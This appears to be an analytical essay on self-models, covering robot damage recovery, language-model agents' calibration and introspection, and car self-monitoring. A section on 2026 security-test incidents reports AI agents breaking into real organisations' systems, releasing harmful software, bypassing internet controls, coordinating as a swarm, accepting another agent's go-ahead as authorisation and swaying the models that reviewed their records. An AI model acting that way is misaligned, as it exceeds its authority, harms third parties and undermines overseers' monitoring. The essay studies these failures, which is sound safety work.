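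In 1986 Brooks proposed controlling robots by stacking complete behaviours in layers. His first robot, Allen, carried a ring of sonar sensors. The bottom layer used their readings to move Allen away from nearby objects and to stop it if something lay directly ahead. Brooks got this layer working on its own before he added a second, which chose a new random heading every few seconds, and a third, which picked a distant open place and steered towards it. A higher layer could affect a lower one only by blocking or replacing some of its signals. When the third layer sent a heading, it replaced the random one, while the bottom layer kept steering Allen round chair legs. If the third layer failed, Allen went back to wandering without hitting things.

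Genghis, a six-legged robot from 1989, walked over rough ground using 57 small programs, many of which controlled only one leg. None of them held a description of the whole body or of the terrain. Herbert, another robot, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm received no signal that the robot had reached a can. The arm started to move when the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between its fingers. If a person handed Herbert a can, it would therefore carry the can away as if it had found it. Brooks summed up the approach as "the world is its own best model," meaning that the world is always up to date, so a robot that senses it often enough does not need a copy.

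By the same reasoning, a leg is its own best model if sensors measure its load and angle often enough. But sensors measure only the present, so a purely layered robot can't work out whether its arm is long enough to reach a high shelf without trying. A failed reach does no harm when the object is an empty can. The philosopher David Kirsh objected in 1991 that reflexes would not extend to tasks that depend on absent things or on comparing possible futures. Brooks considered it an empirical question how far the layers could go. Damage is a good test, because reflexes tuned for six legs may not work with five.

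### Inferring a new body after an injury

A robot can also respond to damage by working out how its body has changed. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) credit Josh Bongard and his colleagues with an important step in this direction, a four-legged "starfish" robot from 2006. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two tilt sensors. Its software started with no information about how the parts were connected.

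The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A search program then produced 15 candidate bodies, each a simulated arrangement of parts that would have tilted in roughly the same way. The program looked for the movement for which the candidates' predicted tilts differed most, since its result would be the most informative, and the robot performed it. After 16 such cycles, the program took the most accurate candidate and searched for a way to walk, entirely in simulation. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. Starting again from the old model, the program inferred that one limb had become shorter and produced a different gait that still carried the robot forward.

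Bongard's team ran each version of the procedure 30 times before the damage and 30 times after it. The starfish found its correct body shape more often than two versions that chose their movements at random. Those versions also built self-models, so the comparison shows that a robot that models itself should choose its experiments well, but it doesn't show that modelling is better than going without. The damaged robot also had some help, because it started from the best model from any earlier run, and the search could change the size of its limbs but not how they were connected.

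Koos and colleagues point out that only about half of the runs arrived at a correct model. They programmed their own version of the algorithm for a six-legged robot with 18 motors and ran it five times on each of three kinds of damage. None of the runs found a working gait, although each took about 250 minutes. Sometimes the algorithm inferred the wrong body. At other times, a gait that worked in simulation made the real robot fall over or walk backwards, even before any damage. Koos and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and a better simulator might have helped. Still, an inaccurate self-model can evidently be harmful if the robot relies on it completely.

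### Learning which predictions to trust

Koos and colleagues' method, T-Resilience, uses the simulation of the intact robot without ever updating it. A search program maintains 100 candidate gaits and improves them over 1,000 rounds. It favours gaits that carry the simulated robot far, differ from the other candidates, and are likely to be reproduced by the real robot. Every 40 rounds, the real robot tries one candidate for three seconds. A second program learns from the difference between the predicted and measured distance, and estimates that difference for untested gaits from the pattern in which the robot's feet touch the ground.

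If a middle leg is missing, gaits that depend on it perform worse than predicted, and the search moves towards gaits that don't use it. The software doesn't record which leg is missing. The process took 25 tests and about 20 minutes, including about six minutes of robot movement.

One comparison was with a robot that had no self-model and tried small random changes to its gait, keeping those that helped. After 25 tests each, T-Resilience produced gaits 1.4 to 3.4 times as fast, depending on the damage, although the smallest difference, for a missing hind leg, was not statistically clear. When both methods had 20 minutes instead, the difference for a shortened leg was also not statistically clear. The missing hind leg was a hard case because the model of the undamaged robot was too inaccurate. About half of the tests tipped the robot over, and the researchers had to discard them.

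The self-model also helped detect measurement errors, which matters more for safety. The robot used its own camera to estimate how far it had walked, and the method without a model sometimes settled on gaits that made the camera software overestimate the distance. T-Resilience rejected these gaits because the measured distance did not match the self-model's prediction. Brooks's approach has no such check, since a robot that uses the world as its model must rely on its sensors.

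### Searching a prepared map of gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, shortened the twenty minutes that a robot was out of action by doing most of the search for a gait before the robot started work. Their program simulated millions of gaits on an intact six-legged robot and sorted them by the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five possible values for each leg, the six legs had 15,625 combinations, and the program kept the fastest gait it found for each. The resulting map held about 13,000 gaits.

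When the robot's measured speed drops, it picks a promising gait from the map and tries it. It then corrects the predicted speed of that gait and, to a lesser extent, of its neighbours in the map, because the damage should have similar effects on gaits that use the legs in similar proportions. The search stops once a tested gait's speed exceeds 90 per cent of the highest speed that the corrected map predicts for any gait. Across four kinds of structural damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and 8 trials. The slowest 5 per cent of runs took more than 134 seconds.

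The two studies used similar robots and some of the same injuries. The table gives median speeds in metres per second, with Koos and colleagues' figures converted from the distance covered in three seconds. The control programs had 24 adjustable numbers per gait in the first study and 36 in the second, and the old gaits also differed in speed. Comparing each robot before and after recovery is therefore safer than comparing the two methods.

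| Damage | Old gait, Koos and colleagues | After T-Resilience | Old gait, Cully and colleagues | After map search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg without power | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One middle leg missing | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One hind leg missing | 0.00 | 0.10 | – | – |

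Cully and colleagues also tried the method on a robot arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. They broke or offset its joints in 14 ways, and the arm usually recovered in less than 30 seconds and fewer than 10 trials.

The robots use a self-model to recover, although the researchers emphasise that the robots do not diagnose the damage. The map counts as a self-model here because it comes from a simulation of the robot's own body, it predicts what that body can do, and the robot uses it to choose its next movement. It describes the body's abilities rather than its parts. Recovery seems to depend largely on the map. When the researchers removed it and ran a standard version of the same search directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait, the search found no gait that worked.

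### Reflexes that reorganise themselves

The best evidence for Brooks's side comes from a robot modelled on the brittle star, a relative of the starfish that has five flexible arms and no central brain. A brittle star that loses arms to a predator crawls away on the others almost at once. Kano, Sato and colleagues cut arms from living brittle stars to see how the remaining ones shared the work, then built a five-armed robot with two joints per arm to test their explanation (*A brittle star-like robot capable of immediately adapting to unexpected physical damage*, 2017).

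Each arm follows the same local rule. It twitches at random until it meets resistance from the ground. If the resistance would help push the body in the desired direction, the arm pushes harder. If not, it does nothing. Once the arm has swung far enough, it lifts and swings back. Almost all coordination happens through the body. When one arm pushes, the central disc turns slightly, which presses the arm on the other side against the ground and triggers its push. When the robot was raised on a stand so that its arms touched nothing, the arms moved at random.

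When the researchers broke the ends of arms while the robot was crawling, it resumed coordinated movement within a few seconds. They also tested six arrangements with one or more arms removed beforehand, running each 10 or 11 times. The robot's speed did not fall significantly in four of these, but it was clearly slower in the other two, where only one arm was positioned to push. The researchers had tuned the rule by hand on the intact robot and changed nothing after the damage.

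The brittle-star robot is a counterexample to any general claim that a robot needs a self-model to recover from injury, at least if a self-model means more than a crude reading of the forces on each arm. It has no map of its abilities and no record of its missing parts, yet it recovers faster than any of the six-legged robots. Its shape explains much of this. It lies flat and can't fall over, and its five arms are interchangeable, so the same rule works for every arm. A six-legged robot that loses a hind leg may tip over before any reflex can help. The brittle-star robot also had an easier task, because a person set its direction with a joystick and it only had to crawl across carpet or artificial grass.

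### Recovering in the middle of a job

In most learning experiments, someone puts the robot back at its starting point after each trial, but a damaged robot in a collapsed building has no one to do this. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, note that people had to rescue many robots after hardware failures in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots. Their own robot recovers from damage while continuing its task.

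Before the mission, the program uses a simulation of the intact robot to build a store of about 1,500 short movements. After the robot is damaged, a planner looks several movements ahead, accounting for the walls and the uncertainty of its predictions, and selects one movement. The robot performs it for three seconds, compares the result with the prediction, corrects its predictions for similar movements and plans again from its new position.

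The researchers removed the right middle leg from a real six-legged robot and made it walk to a series of targets, 2.8 metres apart. In an open arena, the robot needed a median of 13 movements per target when it corrected its old store, and 28 when it planned with the store uncorrected. With an obstacle in the middle, the figures were 18 and 25, and the uncorrected version tended to get stuck against the obstacle. A third method, which learned a complete model of the damaged body from scratch, never reached a target in simulation, even with 100 movements for each one. On this evidence, an outdated self-model is worth keeping if the robot corrects it.

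These results come from five runs in each arena. The robot needed an external motion-capture system to track its position, a known map, and up to a minute to compute between movements. In a real ruin, a robot would have neither motion capture nor a known map, and it might not have a minute between movements.

A robot that learns on the job may also walk worse while it tries new gaits. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) measures this effect. Kim, an independent researcher, simulated a six-legged robot in 108 tasks after it had lost a leg, lost the end of a leg or had a leg lock in place. The robot could try up to ten gaits for a second or so each. Kim scored its walking from 0 to 1 based on speed, straightness, energy use and stability. The gait the robot finally chose scored 0.086 higher on average than the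 one it would have kept without adapting. But when Kim also counted its walking during the trials, the average gain shrank to 0.009, too small to distinguish from zero. With a locked leg, the old gait still worked fairly well, and the robot probably lost about as much by trying alternatives as it gained.

Kim's method also beat a search modelled on that of Cully and colleagues, by 0.106 in final quality. However, only Kim's program received information about which leg was damaged and how, so part of the gain may come from that information rather than from a better way of choosing gaits. This makes the result more interesting for the question of self-models, though Kim did not set out to separate the two effects. The robot still walked poorly after losing all or part of a leg, whichever method it used.

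### When a self-model pays for itself

The brittle-star robot and the six-legged robots differ in too many ways to show which kinds of body benefit from a self-model. *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) investigated that question directly, using six simulated robots with different numbers of joints. It compared two ways of learning to walk from the same amount of experience.

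In the first robot, a standard reinforcement-learning program learned a walking policy directly. In the second, a program used recordings of the robot moving at random to learn a self-model, which predicted the robot's next position and speed from its current state and motor commands. The same reinforcement-learning program then trained on these predictions, without any further data on the robot's movements. The researchers plotted the second robot's performance, as a percentage of the first's, against the number of joints.

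With 1,000 recorded states for each method, the self-model's advantage grew roughly in a straight line with the number of joints, and that line accounted for 90 per cent of the variation between the six robots (R² = 0.90). The advantage was greatest when data were scarce. After a four-legged robot learned to walk inside its self-model, it used the same self-model to learn to jump, with no new recordings.

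Kwiatkowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real four-legged robot with 12 joints, using 6,000 recorded states, and report an improvement of 3,000 per cent. This figure is less impressive than it looks because the robot without a self-model never walked forward, and even a small gain over a baseline near zero can be a very large percentage. The same problem may affect the simulated results, since a complex robot with little data will do badly without a model, which makes the relative improvement large.

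They also overstate the result when they attribute 90 per cent of the improvement purely to complexity. The comparison has only six data points, one for each robot, and bodies with more joints differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall. The self-model learned from a robot moving on a floor, so its predictions combined the body with the ground, just as the transition probabilities in the theorems do. I would rely on the narrower finding that a self-model helps a complicated body learn from little data.

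Hod Lipson, who co-wrote the study and was a member of the starfish team, has since worked on making self-models easier to acquire. In 2025 he, Yuhang Hu and Jiong Lin reported that a robot could learn how its body moves from short videos taken by a single ordinary camera, and use what it learned to adapt after damage. This work does not show which machines need self-models.

A car would be near the simple end of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' scale because it mainly steers, accelerates and brakes. Its makers can also collect millions of miles of data. This suggests that a learned model of its body would add little to how quickly it learns to drive. But the experiment measured learning speed in undamaged robots, and a failure in one of a car's few controls can kill someone.

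### Winfield's robots that simulate themselves

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, has made the strongest claim for self-models in the name of safety. He argues that a robot can't be safe in an unpredictable place unless it is self-aware. By this he means something modest, that the robot contains a simulation of itself and its surroundings and uses it to try out actions before taking them. His robots repeat the following loop about twice a second:

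1. A tracking system supplies the positions of the robot and nearby objects, and the robot sets its simulator to match.
2. The simulator plays out some thirty possible next moves, each for several seconds, along with the likely movements of the others.
3. A scoring program rates each outcome for danger to the robot and to the others.
4. The robot's ordinary controller uses the scores to rule out dangerous moves and choose among the rest.

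In experiments published in 2014, Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu used small wheeled robots in an arena containing an imaginary hole. One robot had the simulator, while others stood in for people and had only simple collision avoidance. When one "person" headed for the hole, the simulating robot moved into its path and turned it aside. When two were in danger at once, it often failed, and in 14 of 33 runs it saved neither. Even with good forecasts, the robot scored its options afresh each time and kept no record of its previous choice, so a slight change in position could send it from one "person" towards the other until it was too late to save either.

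Blum, Winfield and Verena Hafner later compared a simulating robot with a purely reactive one as each navigated past other moving robots. The simulating robot kept a safer distance but took longer. This is fairer evidence for Winfield's view, because both robots faced the same traffic. But the claim is that self-simulation is necessary, and the experiment shows only that it was safer than one particular set of reflexes. A reactive robot that kept a wider margin might have been as safe and as slow.

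The environment was "unpredictable" only in a limited sense. The designers had programmed the simulator with what the hole was and how the other robots moved. If the floor had been wet, or a "person" had begun to run, all thirty simulations would have been wrong. Self-simulation helps when the individual events are unexpected but the kinds of event are familiar. It also does not determine whose interests the robot serves. In 2018 Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield showed that small changes to the scoring could turn a helpful robot of this type into a competitive or aggressive one with the same self-model.

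### From the laboratory to dangerous work

The damage experiments are most useful for showing what is possible, since one robot that recovers by reflex refutes the claim that none can. They provide much weaker evidence about how often a machine will fail, which is what a regulator needs to know. Cully and colleagues ran 240 experiments in their main series on the six-legged robot, an unusually large number for this field. Even if all of them had ended well, a failure rate as high as 1 in 80 would still have been compatible with the result at the 95 per cent confidence level. This calculation treats the runs as independent, although they all used one robot in one laboratory.

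The robots could also fail without serious consequences while they learned. Trying eight gaits in 66 seconds is quick for a walking robot, but a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers almost a kilometre in that time, and it can't try eight ways of braking as it approaches a crossing. A car can stop before experimenting, but an aircraft can't. An aircraft would need to adapt within a few seconds, as the brittle-star robot did, or have a controller that already covers the fault and needs no trials.

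The researchers chose obvious injuries. In Koos and colleagues' tests, the old gait lost about two-thirds or more of its distance after every kind of damage, so a robot could detect a problem just by measuring its speed. By contrast, a car whose brakes have lost half their force drives normally and still stops at traffic lights, where it brakes gently. Its performance drops only in an emergency, when there is no time left to learn. A robot that revises its self-model only after its performance falls would miss this fault, as would one that relies on reflexes. A car could detect the fault earlier by estimating its braking force at every ordinary stop.

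## Tests of whether language-model agents know their own limits

Software without a body can also misjudge what it can do. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained on text, chooses actions such as running a command or editing a file and then reads the results. People already use such agents to write code and operate computers, so the agents offer a test of self-models outside robotics. They are easier to study than a walking robot in one respect, because they can state their estimates in words and researchers can compare those estimates with what happens.

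### When an agent should decline a task

Suppose an agent gains 1 point if it succeeds at a task, loses 9 if it fails, and scores 0 if it declines. If its chance of success is *p*, attempting the task is worth *p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9 points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. More generally, if the agent loses λ points for failing, it should act only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ) (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*).

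Now suppose the agent reports 95 per cent confidence in every task but succeeds at only 70 per cent of them. It expects to gain half a point per task, so it accepts them all. Over 100 tasks it expects to gain 50 points in total, but it gains 70 and loses 270. Its total is −200, which is worse than if it had declined every task.

This agent is poorly calibrated: its stated confidence does not match how often it succeeds. Correcting its estimate to 70 per cent would make it decline every task, which would prevent the loss but earn no points. To earn points it also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher estimates to the tasks it will complete. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of success on 60 of the tasks and a 32.5 per cent chance on the other 40, which still averages 70 per cent. An agent that could tell the two groups apart would attempt only the 60 and score about 30 points.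 Researchers usually measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Predicting success before and during a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they were more likely to solve. More capable models did not reliably give better estimates, and only the Claude models showed a trend of improvement. The models might have judged better with hidden reasoning, but the researchers had to switch it off because a model could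 otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

In a second experiment, each model acted as a contractor and could accept or decline each of nine programming jobs, offered one after another. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model had a 50 per cent chance of being able to do each one. A model that accepted every job, or accepted jobs at random, would break even on average, while one that accepted only the jobs it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per job offered.

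The models learned the result of each job they accepted. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered. It began to profit because it declined the doubtful jobs, which it could already distinguish to some extent, and not because it had become better at ranking them. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The jobs were probably easier to tell apart than ordinary work, because they came from tasks that the models in the original group had either all solved or all failed.

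Barkan and colleagues also tested ten models on 499 longer tasks, each of which involved fixing a bug in a real software project. After every step, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than at the first step. The models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

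*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder repairs. A second copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the first copy's chance of success. The table gives the average estimates.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters of the way | After the repair |
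|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Unlike the Sonnet models in the earlier study, these models became less confident as they worked. But their confidence fell by almost the same amount on successful and failed repairs, so the drop was of little use for deciding when to stop. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's estimate was too low. Gemini's estimates averaged 99 per cent before the work started. Under the rule of 1 point gained and 9 lost, it would have accepted nearly every task, and at a success rate of 22 per cent, accepting every task loses an average of 6.8 points per task.

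Seeing the finished repair did not seem to help. All three models distinguished success from failure slightly better before the work began (0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini) than after it (0.58, 0.55 and 0.51), although 100 tasks are too few to confirm the differences. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking repair reassures the copy of the model that reviews it. When they told the copy to look for bugs instead of checking that the repair was correct, its overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT, however, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs alike, which an engineer could have done by subtracting a constant.

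*Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and success in other long tasks. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77 per cent, but they succeeded 31 per cent of the time. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65 per cent, which was closer to their success rate, but they might already have taken a harmful action by then.

Even a good discrimination score can be misleading. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a score pooled over all steps and tasks reflects not only foresight but also task difficulty and how many steps the agent has taken. For example, if hard tasks take more steps, a program that lowers its confidence by one point at every step will seem to foresee failure, although it has no information about its own abilities.

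Some of the missing information is available inside the agent. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained small programs to predict success from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Across three kinds of programming task and three fairly small models, these predictions were better than those based on the agent's visible output. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used a separate program to forecast success from signs of confidence across the agent's whole course of action, and it also did better than existing methods. In both designs the forecast comes from a program outside the agent, and it becomes part of the agent's self-model only if it affects what the agent does next.

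Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. tested models that developers have since replaced, so current agents may be less overconfident. But greater ability alone did not lead to better self-assessment among the models they compared.

### Reporting internal states and learned behaviour

An agent could have useful information about itself without forecasting its success, and some of this information can be stored during training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as preferring risky bets, without describing the behaviour to them. The models could then describe it. The same year, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a choice, such as a flat's price and size. The models reported these weights accurately. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may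 come from stored knowledge. Such knowledge can't show whether a model has since changed, just as a car's specification sheet can't show whether its brakes have worn.

Without such special training, models seem to describe their own habits poorly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A panel of language models also rated the samples, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ones. The models' self-descriptions were most accurate for wordiness, with a correlation of 0.40.

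To detect a new fault, an agent would have to monitor itself while it runs. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for this ability in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in 2025). He measured the difference between a model's activations for a concept and its activations for neutral text, then added that difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might "inject" thoughts in this way, and he asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes answered that it did and correctly named the concept, which in one case was text in capital letters. It reported the injection immediately, before its own output could have revealed the concept. Lindsey cautions that the more vivid details in these answers may have no basis in the model's internal state.

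Injecting a disturbance into a model's activations might make it say "yes" more often, whether or not it detects the disturbance. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in small models by asking unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection pushed the models towards "yes" just as strongly on these questions, so their apparent detections were only a general bias. Lindsey had used the same control with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found no such bias. The wording of the prompt also affects the answers. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model asked plainly about an earlier injection almost always denied it. When the prompt also explained how a model might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" was about 40 per cent after a real injection and under 1 per cent without one.

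Other critics accept that models detect something but question what they detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect an anomaly but cannot reliably identify the concept. Singh and colleagues go further, doubting that models detect interference with their activations in particular. In Lindsey's design, every unusual trial was also an injected one, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would score perfectly. Singh and colleagues added trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without injecting anything into its activations. Four models often classified these as injections, even after instructions on how to tell the two apart. Outsiders can't run this test on Claude, so all four were openly available models, and the result does not directly refute Lindsey's.

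Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own representations. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, which would not be introspection in their sense. Such a rule might still be valuable for safety, just as a thermometer that limits a car's speed when the brakes get hot is useful without representing the car's representations. The more practical worry is that an alarm triggered by unusual prompts as well as internal faults would cause many unnecessary stops. The experiments also tested only what the models reported, not whether a model that noticed interference would behave more cautiously.

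### Recognising a real system and the limits of a task

The most detailed evidence on whether agents recognise their situation and authority comes from failures that two developers disclosed in the summer of 2026. In both cases, agents taking part in security tests gained access to real computer systems belonging to other organisations. The agents had been assigned to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and were left to choose how to do it.

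Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet connection. This was false, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The instructions also set no limits on where the agent could look for the text. The three models involved reacted differently when they met signs that a target was real:

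- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it had reached a real company's system. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four.
- Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Its training text may have come from before that year, in which case it was also wrong about its own place in time.
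- An unreleased research model worked out late in its run that its target was real, and stopped without prompting.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to a failure of operations and test set-up than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their aims match their developers'). For Mythos 5, the account mostly supports this. The false instructions gave the agent a mistaken view of the situation, but it kept that view despite considerable evidence against it, and Anthropic itself criticises the lengths to which it went.

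The case of Opus 4.7 fits the explanation less well, because the agent correctly identified the system as real and continued anyway. Anthropic attributes this to an assumption that real targets were part of the challenge, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. The agent failed to infer a limit that most people would have thought obvious, though it did not break any explicit one. The research model did infer the limit, but Anthropic acknowledges that one run is not enough to show that newer models are better at this.

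OpenAI's incident involved many more agents and clearer limits. In July 2026, agents in its security tests bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*, the investigators counted about 700 participating agents, and OpenAI confirmed the figure. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages.

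OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but put the goal first. Other agents considered it unethical and refused to take part. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research and likewise found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. This is evidence that these agents disregarded limits they knew about rather than misunderstood the situation.

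Mistaken beliefs were partly responsible, though. One agent paused because it had no permission to harm real systems. Within six minutes, another agent told it to go ahead, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. It knew the limit but was wrong about who could lift it. Many agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. They already had the hidden text but believed the scoring program would reject it without proof that they had used the intended method. The program didn't check the method, so continuing to attack Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

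OpenAI also blames the test set-up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The threshold formula may explain why the agents did not give up. If an agent scores no worse for failing than for stopping, λ is zero and so is the confidence it needs to continue. It then has no reason to stop, even if it correctly predicts that it will almost certainly fail. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of scoring programs that reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Asking for clarification and stopping safely are similar to a driverless car asking a remote human for help or pulling over.

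Both accounts come from companies with an interest in how the public assigns blame, and the outside check on OpenAI was limited. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and restricted it to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. METR used AI models to analyse the agents' records, and METR's chief scientist said that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed those models. The agents' own written reasoning directly supports the finding that some of them knew they were exceeding their scope. It is less certain how many knew and how much that knowledge affected what they did.

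### Whether an accurate report changes what an agent does

The main objection to relying on self-knowledge for safety is that an agent may report a limit accurately and still not act on it, as when the OpenAI agents noted a limit and then crossed it. Wang and colleagues tested this by telling models the penalty for a wrong answer and letting them decline to answer. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a correct answer. At 100 times the reward, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent confident. The models almost never declined, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed either. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

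Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold rule on the models' behalf, using each model's stated confidence to decide which of its answers to keep. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The models had therefore failed to use helpful information in their own confidence. But every score was still below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Wang and colleagues describe the models as knowing that they might be wrong, yet most were also severely overconfident on these questions, so they failed because of poor self-knowledge as well as a failure to act on what they knew.

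The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues is compatible with this result, although it seems to contradict it. They found that a model's stated confidence predicted quite consistently whether it would accept a job, and concluded that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. But the contracts always carried the same $1 penalty, and a model can apply a fixed confidence threshold consistently and still fail to raise it when the stakes rise. Having to write its estimate immediately before deciding may also have made the model more consistent. Neither experiment shows what an agent will do in the middle of a long task, when stopping means abandoning work it has already done.

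*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's reported confidence predicted its later decisions better than it predicted whether its answer was right. This suggests that the reports are connected to the model's actions, but the number may reflect how committed the model is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be true. Such an agent would act in line with its reports and still be unsafe, like the one that reports 95 per cent confidence and succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

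Developers can make up for part of this by placing limits outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did with their threshold rule. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same kind of test. Running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its existing program for monitoring agents' written reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

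## How vehicles and spacecraft monitor their own condition

Cars, spacecraft and underwater robots, like language-model agents, need an accurate estimate of what they can do, and that estimate has to change their behaviour. Their engineers have an advantage over developers of language-model agents because a camera or a thruster has a known purpose and fairly few ways to fail, so they can decide in advance what to measure. Research groups have built this kind of monitoring into prototype cars, and NASA has used it in space.

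### What a car can represent about itself

Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig define a car's self-representation as the set of explicit models from which it can infer its own state and assess its possible actions (*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, 2020). Self-perception is the process of generating that knowledge from measurements, which can come from outward-looking sensors as well as internal ones. For example, a camera that shows the car drifting towards the kerb while the steering wheel is straight provides information about the steering. A self-aware car has both self-representation and self-perception, and can also predict what its abilities will be later in the journey.

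In Nolte and colleagues' scheme, the car's self-representation includes its shape, equations for how it moves, a rating of each of its abilities, and a description of which programs run on which computers. They leave out the car's goals, and therefore its authority, because goals come from outside the car. They concede that one could argue for including goals if the car chose its own missions.

These models help a car rule out actions. The car excludes some manoeuvres based on its surroundings and others based on its own condition, then chooses from those that remain. Nolte and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical example of two automated cars that are both due to drive straight across a junction. One has lost its view to the rear. It can still cross, but it shouldn't brake hard, because another vehicle may be close behind. The other has lost its view to the left and can't see one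 arm of the junction, so its only safe option is to stop. A diagnostic program that reported only "one sensor lost" would treat these faults alike.

Nolte and colleagues argue that even a car with a duplicate of every sensor, computer and actuator would need models of its shape, motion and abilities, because it must still notice when it is about to leave its operating domain. It could do without only the description of its own hardware and software. If a part failed, its duplicate would take over and the car would drive exactly as before, so the car would hardly need to know about the failure. They also expect full duplication to cost too much.

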